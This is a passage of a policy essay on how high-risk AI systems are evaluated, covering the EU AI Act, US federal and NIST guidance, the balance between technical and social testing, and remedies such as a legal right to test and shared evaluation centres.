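The EU's AI Act requires both technical and social evidence about high-risk systems. Article 15 requires the companies that make these systems to ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from some of the organisations that use the systems, including public bodies and companies that assess people's creditworthiness. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, who it is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, and what they will do if it does.

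The rights assessment covers more of what matters to the people affected, but it is mainly a forecast. An organisation can complete the assessment without observing anyone use the system. Amsterdam completed a human-rights assessment of its welfare model before the pilot revealed bias in live use. An assessment is still useful if the organisation can use it to decide what to look for in a pilot.

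Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The UK government has published guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions. The guidance can improve the evaluations that departments choose to do, but it doesn't require anyone to do one.

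A 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Ho and colleagues consider these rules and their 2024 predecessors the most concrete in federal law, but a new administration can rescind them because they aren't in a statute.

Practice also falls short of the instructions. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affected people's rights, including facial recognition and real-time translation for officers. Its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. The department does track the performance of a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo, and reported beating every target. Those targets covered things like uptime and the value of drugs seized, but none measured how often the system flagged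 an innocent person.

A randomized trial in Colorado shows what such targets can miss. It tested an AI assistant for staff who process benefit claims. The staff liked the assistant, and results were better than in the past, but it didn't save the time it was supposed to. An agency that relied on staff feedback would probably have bought it expecting to save time.

American schools are at an even earlier stage. Digital Promise's *Evaluating AI in Education* (2026) reviewed guidance from 32 states and Puerto Rico and found that most efforts to evaluate AI were still "nascent and exploratory". Wisconsin, an encouraging exception, is piloting AI in subjects such as maths and comparing pupils' progress with that of classes without it.

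### Social topics in NIST's risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide that many evaluators consult, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthiness. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment on 9 December, renamed the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0* (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The draft's wording could still change.

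Deleting these references could matter because organisations often use such a framework to decide what a responsible evaluation should include, although anyone could still measure bias or energy use. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias wasn't a priority and was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. But the White House's instruction can't explain the sharp drop in environmental reporting, because most of that drop had happened by the end of 2023.

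The US government's testing priorities have also narrowed. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign AI systems. NIST has continued some sociotechnical work, including the manual that followed its ARIA pilot. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the next month that it was still unpublished. Without the text, outsiders can't judge whether the framework calls for evidence about users.

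### Should technical tests come first?

There is a good argument for the center's priorities. If a model can break into a company's computer network, anyone with access to the model might be able to do so the day it is released, and nobody can undo a theft of medical records. Evaluators can test this ability directly by seeing whether the model can break into an isolated copy of a network. Almost everyone agrees such a break-in would be bad, so evaluators don't need a panel of stakeholders to interpret the result.

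Social effects are much harder to test before release. People disagree about what counts as fair, and standards can vary between countries. Many effects also depend on choices the developer doesn't control, such as how a school uses a chatbot. A developer with two weeks and ten testers before a release can reasonably focus on the dangers that are most severe and hardest to reverse. Some social problems can be fixed quickly after release, for example when a school finds its pupils copying answers and changes its rules.

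But evaluating severe risks also requires evidence about people. A test of a model alone measures what it can do, not how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. In 2023, the research organisation RAND studied planning for biological attacks. Some teams used a language model and the internet, and others used only the internet. The model didn't make the plans more viable. Without the internet-only teams, evaluators might have blamed the model for information that was already online. The result is too old to reassure anyone about current models, but evaluations of them still need a comparison group.

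Some of the worst harms from automated systems have come from ordinary administration, with no attacker involved. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the harm built up over six years. Social evidence takes a long time to gather, which is a reason to start collecting it early. People can also dispute the criteria for technical tests. Testers may agree that a model broke into three of ten networks but disagree about whether that should stop its release.

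The argument for putting technical tests first is strongest for a developer about to release a powerful general model. It gives a welfare office or hospital little reason to skip a pilot, because neither is choosing between its own pilot and someone else's cybersecurity test. Different organisations can run these evaluations at the same time, each paying for the one it needs for its own decision.

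### Which remedies would help?

A legal right to test is probably the cheapest remedy. Ho and colleagues suggest making "no testing" clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Federal guidance already says agencies' contracts should allow independent evaluation, so the change would mainly make that protection more durable. Private buyers would still have to negotiate, though the law school's experience suggests that asking for permission to test can be enough. A right for buyers wouldn't help people such as rejected job applicants, who have no contract with the company that made the hiring software and can't test it unless the employer or a regulator provides access.

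Evaluators also need money for tests, even when they have permission to run them. Funders can provide it, and they can insist that the results be public. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that funders have the most leverage in poorer countries, where a few institutions support most of the important AI projects. It compares their role to that of banks under the Equator Principles, which since 2003 have required borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of their projects. It says those requirements created new professions and gave communities a way to seek redress.

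Funders shouldn't demand an impact evaluation from every small organisation they support because, as Rossi warned, most of the findings wouldn't be credible. They should instead pay an independent team to evaluate several projects, and ask each project only to share its data. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution audits in India that supports keeping evaluators independent. Factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully.

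Shared testing centres could help with the costs and skills that evaluations require. A centre could employ engineers and social scientists together, keep a pool of willing schools or clinics, and reuse its methods on each new product. It could also publish detailed results so others needn't pay to repeat the tests. The community project EveryEvalEver collects more than 22,000 model results in a common format, though these are benchmark scores and not studies of users. A centre's findings might not apply to a village clinic with a poor internet connection, so local pilots would still be necessary, but they could be smaller.

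The difficulty is keeping such a centre open. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small US government team, completed more than 120 evaluations for federal agencies from 2015 but no longer exists. MDRC, a nonprofit set up in the 1970s to run trials of social programmes, has lasted for more than fifty years. The Ford Foundation and several federal agencies helped to found it. Ho and colleagues propose a similar organisation for AI. Its founders would be wise to copy MDRC's mix of private and public money so that it could survive a change of government.
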